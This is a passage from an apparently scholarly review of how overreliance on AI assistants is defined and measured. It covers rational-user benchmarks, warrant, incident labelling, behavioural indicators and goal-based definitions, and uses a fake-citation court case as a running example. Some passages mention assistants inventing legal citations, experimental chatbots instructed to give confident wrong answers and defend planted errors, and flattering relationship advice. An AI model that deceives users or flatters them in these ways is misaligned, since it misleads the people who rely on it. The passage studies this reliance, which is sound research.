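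They also found that people who saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw highlighted words, but a smaller discrimination loss. They suggest that knowing the accuracy helped people tell when the AI was more likely to be right than they were. This is a little surprising because a single accuracy figure for all reviews does not show which ones the AI gets wrong.

The reanalysis of Bansal and colleagues' experiment bears most directly on overreliance. Participants answered multiple-choice LSAT questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice came with one of three kinds of explanation or with none. Participants did better than they or the AI would have done alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their scores further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had caused overreliance, because they raised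 scores when the AI was right and lowered them when it was wrong.

Guo and colleagues agree that participants overrelied, since they relied on the AI more often than a rational user would in every condition. But this lowered their scores very little. The mis-reliant benchmark was close to the full benchmark, so participants could have scored almost as well as a rational user while relying on the AI just as often, if they had followed it on the right questions. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong ones. The practical advice is therefore to help people recognise which answers to doubt, rather than to make them more sceptical in general.

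Using the upper bound makes the size of this discrimination loss uncertain. If nothing in the hundred questions indicated where the assistant was wrong, a user who followed it in 34 disagreements chosen at random would average 86.8 points. Measured against the hindsight benchmark of 94, the user would have a discrimination loss of 1.8 despite having no way to tell the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones. A person can work out the answers to LSAT questions, so some of the loss in that experiment was probably avoidable. Discrimination loss was also well above reliance loss when calculated with the lower bound.

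In the remaining experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants assessed the risk that a defendant would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's recommendation together with the case, while others made their own prediction first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that the group that predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Having people predict first seems to have brought their rate of reliance closer to the rational one without helping them recognize when the AI's prediction was better than their own.

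Participants also gave both a probability of rearrest and a yes/no prediction. Guo and colleagues scored both with the same formula, 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for rearrest and 0 otherwise, and conclude that participants were better at the probabilities. But this formula rewards people for expressing doubt. Someone who correctly thinks that a defendant has a 70% chance of rearrest averages 0.79 by answering "70%" but only 0.70 by answering "yes". Part of the difference therefore comes from the form of the answer, not from how well people used the AI.

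Other researchers have used the distinction between rate and discernment to judge remedies. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, interprets the experiment by Bo and colleagues as evidence that adding friction can change how much people rely on a language model without improving their ability to tell good advice from bad.

### From reliance to information

The group's later work is less about how often people follow an AI and more about what each party knows that the other does not. Guo and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers too often score decisions by how they turned out, and cite Microsoft's 2022 review as an example, when they should compare them with the best decision possible on the information available at the time. They define the value of a new piece of information V, to someone who already has the decisions D, as the improvement it would allow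 a rational user to make:

value of V given D = R(D and V) − R(D)

R is again the expected score of a rational user, but the user can now combine everything they have seen instead of only choosing between two answers.

They tested this with 421 people who guessed the prices of 12 houses and then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. One AI used two features that the experimenters had disguised to make them uninterpretable to people, and the other used only features that people understood. The two were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but the first had more information to add to what people already knew. Accuracy alone does not determine how much a person can gain from an AI. People's errors fell by 6.24 percentage points with the first AI and 5.96 with the second. When an explanation highlighted the features that added most to what people already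 knew, the reductions were 6.94 and 5.31 points.

The same paper reanalyses an experiment in which 5,524 people tried to detect faked videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the decision-relevant information available, and people's own decisions contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions contained about 30%, so more than half of the information in those predictions was lost. Counting how often people accepted the AI's errors would not directly show this loss.

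*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), by a different group, divides the loss another way, into the part caused by giving the AI too little weight and the part caused by misjudging how far its evidence overlaps with one's own. A person who makes the second mistake might treat an AI's agreement as independent confirmation when both relied on the same misleading clue. The paper applies this method to ChatBench data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-4o or a smaller Llama model.

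### Patterns of behaviour and single decisions

Because the reliance level describes many decisions, luck in any one of them has little effect on it. A copying user who meets twice as many of the assistant's errors as expected still has a reliance level of 100%, and the rational level depends on how often errors occur in the long run. Luck does affect a user's score. If the assistant's errors are unmarked, Carla underrelies, since a rational user would have followed the assistant every time. Someone with her reliance level would average 86.8, so 3.2 of the 4 points she lost to the copying user came from relying too little, and the other 0.8 from bad luck in which answers she rejected. Over thousands of questions, the share due to luck would shrink towards zero.

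Taken literally, the definition can classify a perfectly rational person as overreliant when the sample is small. Suppose the rational level is 89% because people can recognise about a tenth of disagreements as cases where they should ignore the assistant. A rational person who faces only ten disagreements, none of that kind, will follow the assistant in all ten, and their rate of 100% is above 89%. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the rational level for the cases each person saw.

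A rate also does not show which decision was a mistake. Nobody can say whether the careful or the careless lawyer overrelied by filing one brief, because a single brief gives no meaningful rate. The definition would not help a court decide whether to sanction a lawyer for a particular filing.

A researcher with a year of briefs could treat each citation as a decision to include or leave out. The careless lawyer, who includes everything the assistant suggests, would have a reliance level of 100% on the cases they would not have cited alone. Whether this is too high depends on the signal. If the lawyer sees only the assistant's text, and the invented citations look just like the real ones, accepting all of them might be rational as long as enough are real and the penalty for a false one is small. If the signal includes entries in a legal database, a rational lawyer would reject citations that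 do not appear there, so the careless lawyer overrelies. Like strategy grading, the framework does not cover the decision to look something up.

Adding that decision is possible in principle. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) describes a test whose options include delegating a task to a partner, verifying the partner's work and taking over, each with a stated cost. Appropriate reliance means choosing the actions with the lowest total expected cost over three stages. The test is for language models working with unreliable partners, but a similar calculation could show how often a lawyer should check citations if someone could put a price on the lawyer's time and on the consequences of a false citation.

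People judged by this standard can also object, as they could to Fok and Weld's, that the comparison depends on facts they had no way of knowing. Hullman and colleagues discuss what an experiment needs before researchers can conclude from it that people's decisions are flawed. In their flight example, the person first learns the options, the scoring rule and some background about how the data arise.

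### Answers that are not a choice between two

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* limits the rational user to choosing between the human's answer and the AI's, and acknowledges that this does not suit every real case. For example, someone estimating a number will often settle on a figure between their own and the AI's. The definition gives them no clear reliance level because they took neither answer.

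People can sometimes beat the benchmark meant as an upper limit, even on multiple-choice questions. In the hundred questions, a user who chose correctly at every disagreement and corrected all 6 shared errors would score 100 instead of 94. Conversation makes this more likely, since a user can question the assistant's reasoning until they reach an answer that neither had at the start.

Long answers raise a more basic difficulty because the reliance level counts only disagreements. A person and an assistant who each write a cover letter will never produce the same text, so every case counts if any difference in wording is a disagreement. Counting only differences in substance requires someone to decide which those are. Even then, a user may keep some of the assistant's sentences and rewrite others instead of choosing between two versions.

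The framework needs a human answer for comparison, but it treats supplying that answer and making the final decision as separate roles. When a user has no first draft, researchers can therefore estimate one, as Schemmer and colleagues suggest. The baseline also requires what the assistant would have produced alone, which this estimate does not provide. In a conversation, that output depends on what the user asked and how they followed up.

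The group has since found a way to handle text as evidence. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to extract from a document the findings that would improve on an existing recommendation. In one test, the document is a radiologist's report and the recommendation is a computer's estimate, based on the X-ray, of the chance that a patient has a heart problem. The method turns the report into a list of findings, such as an enlarged heart, each marked present or absent. It then rewards the model for selecting those that would help a rational doctor decide better than with the estimate alone.

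A researcher could break down an assistant's long answer in the same way and ask which parts a rational user would have acted on. But the heart example still ends in a yes-or-no decision, and blood tests later show which answer was correct. When it is unclear how bad each kind of error is, the 2025 paper compares results across a family of scoring rules, but all of those rules still require the true outcome. A person who asks an assistant whether to change careers may never find out which choice was right. Without a score for each possible choice, a researcher can't determine how much a rational user would have relied on the assistant, or whether this person relied on it more.

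## Overreliance as acceptance without warrant, whatever the result

A person has warrant for accepting an assistant's answer if, for example, they have checked it, traced it to a source, or learned from experience that the assistant is usually right on such questions. Some researchers describe overreliance as accepting an output without enough warrant, even if the output is correct. These process-based definitions don't require an answer key or a score for each possible choice. They classify the careless lawyer as overreliant, even though that lawyer filed only real citations. Counting accepted errors would instead classify the careful lawyer as overreliant, for filing an overturned ruling.

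### Labelling 1,339 incidents

Ibrahim and colleagues come close to this kind of definition in two places. One is their phrase "beyond their warranted capabilities", although their abstract omits "warranted". The word could matter a great deal. If an assistant supplies real citations, it is capable of the task, so the careless lawyer did not rely on it beyond its capabilities. But the lawyer had no grounds for thinking it capable, and so may have relied on it beyond its warranted capabilities. Ibrahim and colleagues may not have intended this difference, since the example they give immediately afterwards is accepting incorrect outputs.

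Ibrahim and colleagues' rule for labelling incidents is more clearly about process, as the rule covers reliance without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. They gave three language models the title and description of each of 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, and labelled an incident as overreliance only if all three models agreed. This produced 147 cases, or 11%.

The instructions to the models mix the two kinds of definition. Some of the listed signs concern only how people behaved, such as blindly following recommendations. Another, failing to verify outputs "that turned out to be wrong", also depends on the result. The careless lawyer shows the first sign but not the second.

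The models hardly ever had to choose between them, because a database of harms leaves out cases where unverified reliance did no harm. Suppose 1,000 lawyers file citations they have not read, and 10 of them file an invented one. The database might record those 10, but it won't include the other 990. It can show that unverified reliance sometimes does damage, but not how often. A rise in recorded cases could mean that people check less, or only that more people use AI.

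One of the researchers labelled 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with them on 78. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.528. Ibrahim and colleagues call this moderate and consider it good enough for describing trends. The published figures are not quite consistent, because half of the sample should have carried the models' overreliance label but the reported share is 37%. Even so, labels based on the same description can evidently differ on whether someone's checking was adequate.

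### The argument from luck

The case for ignoring results has four steps:

1. Whether someone relied more than they should depends only on what they did and what grounds they had at the time.
2. The careless lawyer did the same thing, on the same grounds, as another lawyer whose assistant happened to invent the citations.
3. The lawyer who filed the invented citations overrelied.
4. Therefore the careless lawyer overrelied too.

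People who define overreliance by outcome accept the third step and reject the first. They can point out that many ordinary words, such as "injury", apply only when an action has a certain result, and that "overreliance" could be another. If two drivers run the same red light and one of them hits a pedestrian, both drove recklessly but only one caused an injury.

Fok and Weld's strategy grading is compatible with the first step but does not always support the third, because under it neither lawyer is at fault if the assistant could be expected to outperform them. Anyone who accepts all four steps therefore needs a standard other than the result or the assistant's expected performance. Warrant is such a standard, because neither lawyer had any reason to believe that the citations were real.

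Psychology gives some reason to distrust the feeling that the careless lawyer did nothing wrong. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, including everything relevant that the decision-maker had known. The students rated the decision-maker's thinking as better when the result was good, although those who were asked said that results should not count. This casts some doubt on the incident labels, because everyone who labelled the incidents was reading about something that had already gone wrong, which may have made the checks seem less adequate than they would have seemed beforehand. The finding does not prove the first step, since one can choose to define overreliance by results.

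Results can still be useful evidence when nobody saw the process. An invented citation in a brief strongly suggests that no one looked it up, because a search would have exposed it. A real citation is much weaker evidence that someone checked, because careless lawyers also file many real citations.

American courts have disagreed about the careless lawyer's situation under the same federal rule that the judge applied in the Avianca case. In *Garr v. U.S. Healthcare, Inc.*, two lawyers appealed against sanctions. Their complaint was identical to one that another lawyer had already filed for other clients, apart from the plaintiffs' names and the number of shares they owned. Greenberg (1994), writing for the majority, considered sanctions appropriate. Judge Roth agreed that the lawyers' conduct "fell far short of the ideal" but dissented, arguing that once a court finds that a complaint has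 merit, it should not ask how well the lawyer investigated.

The Ninth Circuit, a different appeals court, took Roth's side in *Keegan Management Co Securities Litigation*. It held that a court may not sanction a lawyer for a well-founded complaint solely because the lawyer failed to make a reasonable inquiry. A court also may not sanction a lawyer who did make one but whose complaint proved unfounded. A definition of overreliance based on this ruling would require both a missing check and a wrong output. Under that definition, neither lawyer overrelied, and the hundred questions include 10 cases of overreliance. But a court can decline to punish conduct that it thinks poor, so the ruling does not show that the careless lawyer relied as a lawyer should.

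### Checks and known records

Under this definition, how much reliance is overreliance depends on what counts as warrant. Suppose the user in the hundred-question example knows that the assistant is right 90% of the time. If only checking an answer can provide warrant, the user overrelies on all hundred answers, including the 90 correct ones. If the assistant's known record is enough, the user overrelies on none of them. The table adds two other users for comparison.

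| | Overreliance if a check is required | Overreliance if a known record is enough | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the 90% record, checks nothing | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Knows nothing about the assistant, checks nothing | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Checks every answer properly, misses 3 errors | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The two users who check nothing submit identical answers and get identical scores. They differ only in what they know about the assistant, so their warrant for accepting its answers can differ even though those answers are equally likely to be correct.

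The user in this example settles on their own answer first, but comparing it with the assistant's is a weak check. The assistant is right on 56 of the 62 questions where the two agree (90%) and on 34 of the 38 where they disagree (89%), so a match gives the user almost no extra reason for confidence in the assistant's answer.

A record of 90% may also be enough for one purpose but not another. If each citation in a brief has a 90% chance of being real, independently of the others, a brief with ten citations has a 35% chance of containing no invented ones. A lawyer who knew this record would have good grounds to believe any single citation, but not to file the brief.

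Philosophers who study epistemic luck, where a belief is true by accident, have proposed tests that differ in a similar way. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) describes several of them. Nozick asked whether a person would stop believing something in nearby circumstances where it was false. The user who copies everything fails this test on every question, because they would have accepted a wrong answer too. Sosa and Williamson asked instead whether the belief could easily have been false. With an assistant that makes one mistake in 100,000 answers, a user might pass without checking anything. With one mistake in ten, the result is unclear because these philosophers don't define "easily".

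*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) similarly defines trust as warranted only if it results from the system's trustworthiness, so that a change in trustworthiness could change the trust. Trust in a trustworthy model can therefore be unwarranted, even if the model always does what the user trusts it to do. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) lists this meaning alongside a weaker one, in which trust is warranted if the capabilities a user perceives match the real ones. Someone who guesses correctly that an assistant is 90% accurate has warranted trust only in the weaker sense.

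The causal test can also apply to reliance, where it is less strict than requiring a check but stricter than accepting any known record. If an update cuts the assistant's accuracy from 90% to 50%, a user who keeps track of its mistakes will soon stop copying its answers, while one who copies them because they sound confident will continue. The two users behaved identically before the update, but only the first had warrant for copying the answers.

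### What a system gives the user to go on

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, describe a similar pair of users. One accepts a correct output after examining the evidence and the uncertainty, and the other accepts it because the interface encourages deference. Comparing reliance with correctness cannot separate them. Karnatak and colleagues place much of the responsibility on the system, which they say must meet three conditions before reliance on it is warranted:

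- It makes the limits of its competence clear when the user is deciding whether to rely on it.
- It lets the user inspect and challenge the basis of an output.
- It treats users and affected communities as credible sources of knowledge.

An accurate system can still fail any of these conditions. One that is right but overstates its certainty fails the condition about limits, while one that invents something can meet that condition by flagging it as unverified. If an assistant gives no sources, its users have little warrant besides its record and what they can look up elsewhere. Still, it seems harsh to say that someone overrelies on an assistant they know to be highly accurate merely because it fails one of the three conditions. Karnatak and colleagues also discuss a account by Ferrario that is more lenient toward such a user, since it treats a person's confidence in a system as justified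 if it came from a reliable way of assessing the system, which could mean relying on a good record of past answers.

Vardi and Sedoc treat warrant as a property of the recommendation instead of the user. For them, a recommendation has more warrant the more widely it holds up when the circumstances vary. To test an assistant's recommendation of one supplier over another, they would ask the same question several times, swap the order of the suppliers, add details such as a tight deadline, and finally broaden the question to related purchases. A recommendation that changes in the first two tests has no warrant, and one that survives all four has strong warrant. Recommendations with more warrant by this method also attracted more agreement among people who considered the same choices. The association was positive for all seven models they examined and statistically significant for six.

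These tests could give a user grounds for accepting advice that nobody can score. But a model that invented the same precedent every time could pass some of them, and Vardi and Sedoc do not assume that the results match the underlying warrant perfectly. A careless user might also accept a strongly warranted recommendation without knowing that it was warranted. By the causal test for trust, that user would still be relying without warrant.

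### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes a version of acceptance without warrant from psychology, "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces their own intuition and deliberation. This can happen whether the answer is right or wrong.

They distinguish surrender from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a limited task, such as arithmetic, but keeps control of the reasoning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) bases the distinction on whether the output supports the user's judgement or replaces it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' work on maths problems, applies the distinction to calculators, which leave the student to decide what to calculate. The distinction is useful because hardly anyone checks a calculator's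 answers, so a definition that treated every unchecked output as overreliance would include nearly all calculator use.

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants. In the first, 359 people answered seven puzzles, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. About two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give correct answers to some puzzles and confident, wrong answers to others. Participants with access used it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, and they were more confident overall than those without it.

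Because chance determined which answers were wrong, these figures give a rough estimate of the lucky cases that an incident database leaves out. If anyone who followed a wrong answer would also have followed a right one to the same puzzle, then participants would have accepted about 86% of the right answers they accepted (79.8 of every 92.7) even if the chatbot had been wrong, so most of the correct acceptances were, in Nozick's terms, true by luck.

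Not all of that 86% was surrender, however. The wrong answers were the tempting ones and came with a short rationale, so some participants may have thought about them and been convinced. Others may have followed the chatbot because ChatGPT had usually been right in their earlier use. If a known record of accuracy is enough for warrant, those participants had some warrant, though the experimenters had secretly made the record misleading.

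Shaw and Nave also say that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and can even be the best policy when the system is statistically superior. Calling something surrender therefore describes how someone reached an answer, and showing that they relied too much requires a further argument.

### Reading overreliance from behaviour

If overreliance depends on how people accept outputs, researchers might be able to detect it in users' on-screen behavior. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, argue that scoring the final result misses much of what happens in a conversation. An error may enter several turns before the end and be hard to trace, and the final score cannot distinguish "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance". They add that every kind of task needs its own scoring method,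 and that using an error-prone language model as the scorer creates what they call a logical paradox.

The experimenters recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting of 77 participants from two universities as they worked on three tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Participants ranked 15 items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The experimenters had instructed the chatbot to include plausible errors, such as false admission prices, and to defend them if challenged. They cut the recordings into segments of 10 to 60 seconds and used a clustering program to group similar ones. Of the 154 groups it found, they kept 54 that predicted overreliance scores well, and 18 of those had significantly high or low scores. They identified five patterns from these.

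| Behaviour | Users with high overreliance | Users with low overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Pasted 5 or 6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted 1 to 3 times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Starting the task | No distinctive pattern | Read the task closely before turning to the chatbot |
| Consulting replies | Switched back to the chatbot for each item they ranked | Read the reply, then ranked the items alone |
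| Editing | Moved quickly to prominent parts of the page and pasted long blocks | Made small changes at precise points |
| Hesitating | Paused, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its answer | No distinctive pattern |

Liu and colleagues define overreliance as accepting incorrect recommendations, and they tested the patterns against accepted errors. For the summary and the trip, a participant's score was the share of planted errors that remained in the final text. For the survival task, it was how much worse their ranking was with the chatbot than without it. The patterns therefore predict outcome-based overreliance. Although they look like signs of missing warrant, they don't show who lacked warrant for the correct parts of an answer. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't track how overreliance changes during a task because they score the final result.

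Liu and colleagues also gave each segment the score for the whole task, so if someone read one paragraph closely and pasted in the rest, their minute of close reading counted as the behaviour of a highly overreliant user. They add that the 15-minute limit may have made people rush, and that they have too little data to build a predictive model. They used GPT-4 to find the errors left in the travel plans, although looking for 20 known errors is easier than judging an open-ended answer.

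The definition affects how designers should use the results. Liu and colleagues suggest that when someone pastes repeatedly, the software could highlight names and numbers for them to verify. For the careless lawyer, whose citations were all real, this would be a false alarm if overreliance means accepting errors, but a correct detection if it means accepting output without warrant. The experiment cannot show which description is right, because its scores were based only on errors.

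The hesitation pattern shows that a check can fail to provide warrant. In the survival task, nine participants paused and then questioned the chatbot, asking for instance why it ranked an item so highly when there is no air on the moon. One of them reported that it "convinced me". This participant had evaluated the answer critically, so the wording of the incident rule leaves it unclear whether they overrelied. But the chatbot they questioned had made the error and had been instructed to stand by it. Similarly, one of the lawyers in the Avianca case asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had supplied were real. A check provides much better warrant if it is independent of the system that gave the answer.

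### Asking software engineers

Surveys can ask about checking directly. de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, questioned 119 software practitioners in 17 countries. Three of the questions concerned overreliance:

- Would they be comfortable using code from a language model in production systems without human review?
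- How often did they prioritise language models over other resources, such as documentation or discussions with peers?
- How often had they ignored coworkers or meetings and trusted a language model to complete their work?

None of the questions is about whether the code worked. A programmer who happily released unreviewed code would count as overrelying even if the code never failed, so this is one of the few studies whose measure fits a process-based definition.

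Most of the engineers said they would not be comfortable using a language model's outputs without review. A minority said they would, and a smaller group would do so only for non-critical tasks. But about half often or very often prioritized language models over other resources, and a clear majority often relied on them instead of engaging with coworkers or meetings. De Souza Santos and colleagues conclude that engineers show overreliance less by accepting outputs without question than by treating the model as their preferred source of support.

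That conclusion applies the concept too broadly. A programmer who asks the assistant first and then tests the code has good warrant for using the code, even without opening the documentation. Someone who told the researchers that they would wait until the model was available again seems to show what Ibrahim and colleagues call overdependence. Preferring the assistant to colleagues and documentation affects warrant mainly if those were the programmer's independent checks and nothing has replaced them.

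The question about review has a different weakness, since it is about what people would be comfortable doing, not what they do. Engineers who know they should review code may say so and still skip the review when busy. Observing whether they opened, ran or changed the code before releasing it would be better evidence.

### How much checking is adequate

Critics can object that "adequate verification" has no definition. Karnatak and colleagues accept that what is adequate will often depend on context, and Vardi and Sedoc deliberately leave "reasonable" undefined. Courts apply similar words by looking at the circumstances. *Ellis v. Ellis et al* quotes an example from the *Garr* judgment in which a client first visits a lawyer the day before the legal deadline. The lawyer may be justified in filing after an inquiry that would have been inadequate with more time. But courts can hear both sides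 of each case, while a researcher with thousands of conversations needs a rule that different people will apply in the same way.

One possible rule is to check whenever checking is worth the cost:

check if p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose an assistant invents one citation in 100, a database search always exposes an invented one, and filing an invented citation costs the lawyer $5,000. A search is then worthwhile if it costs less than $50. For the hundred questions, p is 0.1. If a check always finds the error and a wrong answer loses one point, checking is worth at most a tenth of a point.

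The rule also addresses the complaint that checking everything defeats the purpose of using an assistant. A user who must always verify gains nothing if verifying an answer takes as long as working it out. Under the rule, people can leave unimportant answers unchecked, much as some of the engineers would skip review for non-critical tasks. But the rule also makes the definition more like those that compare people with a rational user. The definition still doesn't depend on how a particular answer turned out, but applying it requires someone to estimate how serious and how common errors are.

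A user who has never checked anything has little basis for such an estimate, so the first few checks help form one as well as catch errors. A user who checks ten random answers from an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time has a 65% chance of finding at least one mistake. Most of the warrant from a known record comes from earlier checks like these, made by the user or someone else.

The stricter version, which requires a check of every answer, has trouble explaining why the source used for the check can go unchecked. The careful lawyer checked the assistant against a legal database but did not verify the database. If every source needs its own check, the lawyer can never finish. If the database's good record warrants accepting its results without a check, an equally good record should warrant accepting an assistant's answers too. A defender of mandatory checking can reply that today's assistants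 have not earned such a record for legal citations, but that reply depends on how reliable assistants are, which could change.

### Circular definitions

The remaining objection is that these definitions can be circular. If "warranted" just means "as much as one should", then telling people not to rely on a system beyond what is warranted only tells them not to rely on it more than they should. Several of the signs in Ibrahim and colleagues' labelling instructions have this problem, including trusting AI "too much", deferring to it when one "should have intervened", and leaving a decision to it when human judgement "was needed". A reader can't apply any of them without already having a view about how much reliance is right.

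The solution is to specify the grounds for acceptance without mentioning overreliance, for example by requiring that the user has opened the cited source, tested the code, or seen the assistant's results on at least 50 similar questions. Any such list will misclassify some cases. A judge who knows a famous precedent by heart doesn't need to open it, and a user can open a source without reading it. But two researchers could apply the list to the same recording and get the same answer.

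A process-based definition can also become circular if people judge a check by its result. Someone who learns that the careful lawyer filed an overturned ruling might conclude that the search was inadequate because an adequate one would have found the problem. By that reasoning, every check that misses an error is inadequate, and the definition condemns every accepted error, just as an outcome-based one does. Vardi and Sedoc guard against a similar mistake by requiring researchers to decide which variations of a question are reasonable independently of whether the recommendation survives them. For the careful lawyer, this would mean deciding whether one up-to-date-looking database is enough before finding out what it missed.

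## Overreliance as failing to reach the user's goal

Ibrahim and colleagues labelled incidents by how carefully people had used AI, but elsewhere in the same paper they propose judging reliance by its results. They want researchers to look beyond whether a language model's output was correct and ask whether the user achieved what they wanted with it. For a given task, they suggest these definitions:

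- Appropriate reliance means relying on the model and getting the desired outcome.
- Overreliance means relying on the model and not getting it.
- Underreliance means failing without the model when only relying on it would have worked.

The main reason given for this definition is that people use the same assistant for tasks with very different standards of success, including personal advice that has no reference answer. A researcher can't mark "apologise to your sister first" as correct or incorrect, but can ask a month later whether the sisters are speaking. Researchers also don't have to decide whether a long answer was complete, since an omission matters only if it keeps the user from the outcome they wanted.

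The best time to measure the outcome depends on the task. Ibrahim and colleagues would measure it immediately for factual questions, but perhaps days or weeks later for advice and plans. They suggest using records of completed tasks, follow-up surveys and long-term tracking of what users do. For personal advice, they add questionnaires about mood, stress and anxiety, and signs of how satisfied people are with their decisions.

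These measures can conflict. A person who leaves a bad relationship on an assistant's advice may be more anxious a week later but glad of it after a year. Ibrahim and colleagues ask both whether users achieved their goals and whether their well-being was preserved, but their definitions mention only the desired outcome. Suppose someone who has been rude to a colleague asks an assistant whether they were right, hoping to hear yes. A flattering reply gives them the outcome they desired, so under the definition their reliance was appropriate. Yet the paper's examples of the effects of overreliance include a user who uncritically accepts flattering relationship advice.

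### A comparison on one side only

If the user's goal in the hundred questions is to get each one right, the user who copies every answer overrelies 10 times. The definition based on accepting incorrect output gives the same count, and both counts include the 6 questions that the user would have got wrong anyway. Underreliance, by contrast, requires that relying would have made a difference. The table compares the copying user with one who ignores the assistant.

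| | Copies every answer | Ignores the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 90: appropriate reliance | 60: no label |
| Fails, but the other policy would have succeeded | 4: overreliance | 34: underreliance |
| Fails, and the other policy would have failed too | 6: overreliance | 6: no label |

Both users fail the 6 questions in the bottom row, but only the one who copied the assistant is blamed. This makes relying on the assistant look worse than ignoring it, even when the choice didn't affect the result.

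The 60 successes without the assistant have no label because Ibrahim and colleagues define appropriate reliance in a way that requires relying on the model. The word "only" in their definition of underreliance is also awkward. Suppose someone ignores an assistant's good advice about a rash and also fails to see a doctor, who would have given the same advice. Under a literal reading of the definition, this is not underreliance, because relying on the assistant was not the only way to succeed. They probably meant to compare relying on the model with what the user actually did.

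The asymmetry could be repaired by adding the missing comparison to the definition of overreliance. Let Y₁ be 1 if the user would reach the goal by relying on the assistant and 0 if not, and let Y₀ be the same for not relying on it:

overreliance as proposed: the user relied, and Y₁ = 0

overreliance as repaired: the user relied, Y₁ = 0 and Y₀ = 1

underreliance: the user did not rely, Y₀ = 0 and Y₁ = 1

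The repaired definition reduces the count for the copying user from 10 to 4, the same as under Schemmer and colleagues' definition. Unlike theirs, it does not require the user to have abandoned a right answer, so it can apply to people who had no answer of their own. Under the repaired definition, the lawyers in the Avianca case overrelied if their goal was to file a brief that the court would accept, since they could probably have done that without ChatGPT. They did not overrely if their goal was to win and their client would have lost anyway. A researcher therefore has to establish the user's goal before counting cases of overreliance.

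### What the comparison would cost

Researchers cannot observe the same person both relying and not relying on an assistant on the same occasion. When the effects of advice take weeks to appear, the person's first answer cannot show what would have happened without it, so researchers would need to follow two groups over time, one with the assistant and one without.

Even a large experiment might not produce a useful count of overreliance cases. Suppose 1,000 jobseekers follow an assistant's advice and 400 are still unemployed after three months, compared with 450 in an otherwise identical group of 1,000 who had no assistant. Under the original definition, there were 400 cases of overreliance, although the assistant seems to have helped on the whole. Under the repaired definition, there could have been anywhere from none to 400. The unemployment figures would be the same whether the assistant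 helped 50 people and harmed nobody, or helped 450 and kept another 400 from getting jobs they would have found alone.

RAIR can be estimated from separate groups by assuming that the assistant never turns a success into a failure. That assumption can't be used here because it rules out overreliance. Researchers could ask the 400 people what they would have done without the assistant, but those who already know that a plan failed may not answer reliably.

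The researchers would also have to choose an alternative to compare with relying on the assistant. A patient who follows an assistant's bad advice might have done no better alone, but might have recovered after seeing a doctor. Whether the patient overrelied depends on what they would have done without the assistant, and many people consult one because seeing a doctor is expensive or slow. The original definition avoids all this work because it requires following up only the people who relied on the assistant.

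### More room for luck

Judging reliance by the user's goal makes outcome luck more important. Suppose the careful lawyer's brief, with its one overturned ruling, supports a motion the lawyer wants to win. Whether the lawyer overrelied then depends partly on how alert the opposing side is. If the opposing side misses the problem and the motion succeeds, the lawyer relied appropriately, but if they spot it and the motion fails, the lawyer overrelied. Under a definition based on correctness, the lawyer overrelied either way, because the ruling was bad law.

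Under the original definition, a lawyer can overrely even on an assistant that made no mistakes. If every citation is sound but the judge denies the motion because the client's evidence is weak, the lawyer relied on the assistant and did not get the desired outcome. The repaired definition excludes this case if the motion would also have failed without the assistant. It still counts a careful lawyer as overrelying if they would have found a better precedent alone and won.

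The longer researchers wait to measure the outcome, the more luck affects it. Suppose someone takes a job on an assistant's sensible advice and is happy after a month, but the employer goes bankrupt after six. Their reliance would count as appropriate in a survey at one month but as overreliance in a survey after the bankruptcy. A survey after a few weeks may suit a holiday plan, but it is too early to show whether a change of career was wise.

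Luck matters less when researchers compare large groups. Ibrahim and colleagues note that some earlier studies tested whether people working with AI did better than people alone, instead of counting cases of overreliance. A company could similarly assign users at random to two versions of an assistant and learn which version helped more of them reach their goals, even if it could not tell which users had relied too much.

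The goal-based definition also differs from one based on correctness when a wrong output still serves the user's goal. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the chatbot gave false admission prices for attractions in Copenhagen. A tourist who budgeted with one of those prices might still have the holiday they wanted. By the goal-based definition, they relied on the chatbot appropriately, which seems reasonable for such a minor error.

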